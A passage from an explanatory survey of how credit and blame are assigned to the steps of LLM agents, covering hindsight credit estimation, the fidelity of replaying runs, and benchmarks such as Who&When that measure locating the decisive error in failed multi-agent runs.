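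The probability in the numerator is hard to estimate because few runs pass through any one situation. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), estimates it with the language model itself, which re-evaluates each action given the outcome. *GraphHCA* (2026) counts the extra pass this takes as a drawback, but HCAPO needs neither a trained critic nor another run of the environment. Zhang rates the evidence for HCAPO as strong too.

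Better training results don't prove that the hindsight estimates are accurate. If an agent guesses which of two links to follow and happens to be right, a model that is shown the outcome may rate the guess as well reasoned. It may also underrate a sensible choice that turned out wrong because the agent lacked a crucial fact. The HCAPO paper acknowledges that small models may reason too poorly to assign credit precisely, and that text containing the outcome differs from the policy's usual input.

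The obvious way to check credit scores is to replay runs with a different action and see how the outcome changes. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) does this in ALFWorld for scores adapted from HCAPO. Because a limited number of replays is a noisy standard, the paper also measures how consistently separate sets of replays rank the same positions.

### Restoring the moment of a decision

Credit by replacement requires both versions of a run to start from the same state, but the recorded text doesn't always restore that state, even when the run involves no environment. A model stores intermediate results for every token as it writes. If an experimenter feeds the text back in, the model recomputes these results, and small rounding differences can lead it to draw different tokens.

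*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter model and four completions per estimate. Credit estimates from re-fed text disagreed with those from the stored state 33.8% of the time and had the opposite sign 3.9% of the time. Two estimates from the same stored state also disagreed 15.1% of the time, so re-feeding accounted for about half of the 33.8%. With eight completions, estimates from the same stored state disagreed only 10.4% of the time, but those from re-fed text still disagreed with the stored state 35.7% of the time. Both rates fell to zero in a smaller test with software that gives identical results however the computer groups its calculations, so the problem has a technical solution for text alone.

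For agents, the systems they act on are a further source of hidden state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. They executed the agent's recorded code unchanged, so no language model was involved. A replay counted as faithful if its printed outputs, database changes, verdict and test counts all matched the original, twice. Only 42 runs passed, but 68 did when Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every interaction.

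Most of the 29 mismatches were minor. In 25 of them, the printed text differed in the expiry time of a login token, and 24 of these ended with the right database and verdict. But a live agent reads the printed text and might react to the difference. In the other four, the database differed but the verdict was the same.

Replays could pass every check and still end in different states. One run with 20 logins passed with and without the resets, and the final databases matched, but the logins had all returned the same token with the resets and different tokens without them. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first. This succeeded without the resets and failed with them, because logging out had cancelled the only token. Measuring the effect of logging out would therefore give a different answer in each replay.

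If nobody can restore the state, more logs may not help. Zhang proves this with two imaginary worlds that produce identical logs. For example, suppose an agent can fetch a file from a server or from a local copy. It chooses based on a status light that is on half the time and isn't logged, and it always succeeds.

| Status light | Action in the log | Result in the log | Other action, world 1 | Other action, world 2 |
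|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | server | success | local copy fails | local copy succeeds |
| Off | local copy | success | server succeeds | server fails |

In world 1, the server would always succeed and the local copy would succeed half the time, so choosing the server has an average effect of +0.5. In world 2, the two are reversed and the effect is −0.5. The logs are the same in both worlds, with half the runs using the server, half using the local copy, and all succeeding. No method given only the text, the action and the outcome can determine whether choosing the server deserves credit or blame. An experimenter could find out by restoring the state, including the light, and trying the other action.

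### Finding the decisive error in a failed run

Developers also want to locate mistakes so that they can repair an agent, whether or not they train it further. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each failure, a judge must name the agent responsible and the step with the decisive error.

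The benchmark calls an error decisive if correcting it, and then correcting the later actions too, would turn failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Read literally, this definition is too broad, because correcting a harmless slip and everything after it would also lead to success. The three expert annotators therefore had to judge which mistake was serious enough to matter. They spent 84 hours on the work, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

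In 2025 the best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in 14.2%. Scores have since risen a lot. *FALAT* (2026) uses a language model to search backwards through the dependencies between steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of failures in which each method identified the exact step.

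| Method | Automatically assembled systems, about 9 steps | Hand-built system, about 29 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 12.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, probe on its activations | 47.6% | 28.6% |

The best models do far better than random guessing, which would be right about 11% of the time on runs of nine steps and 3% on runs of 29, but they still miss about half of the errors or more. They are better at naming the agent at fault, which Opus 5 did in 82% of the hand-built system's failures. The percentages from Zheng, Wu and colleagues imply only about 63 and 28 test runs, so the gap between the two Claude models in the last column is a single run.

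The last two rows compare a small model's answers with the predictions of a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that the model contains information about the error that does not appear in its answers. But unlike the prompted model, the classifier was trained on labelled failures, so it may also have learned patterns in where or how this benchmark's errors occur.

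*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that such regularities can be very strong in Who&When Pro, a larger successor in which the developers inserted an error into each run. A simple classifier that counted the words in each step separately, and so could not compare steps, found the error in all 311 runs of one system and 95% of the runs of another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in only 56% to 59% of the first system's runs. Inserting the error had changed the wording of the step, and in the first system the recorded reasoning also stopped right after it.

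Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. They found almost every error, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The accuracy of the tested models without such training fell by at most 9 points.

Errors that agents make on their own are a better test than inserted ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both kinds, the word-counting classifier located 66% of the inserted errors, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1. On the 55 natural failures, the classifier located only 20%, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each located 55%. Incomplete logs may account for part of the remaining difficulty. Zheng, Wu and colleagues cite the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) as evidence that complete execution records can improve accuracy substantially.

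Some newer work replaces the annotator's judgment with an experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same policy choose again at a step and measures how the outcomes change. *ReplayRCA* (2026) has the judge propose a different action and gives credit if that action works on replay, even if the step changed isn't the earliest cause of the failure. This suits a developer who wants a repair that works. However, the model that continues the run may differ from the one used to choose the repair, a mismatch that *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) examines.
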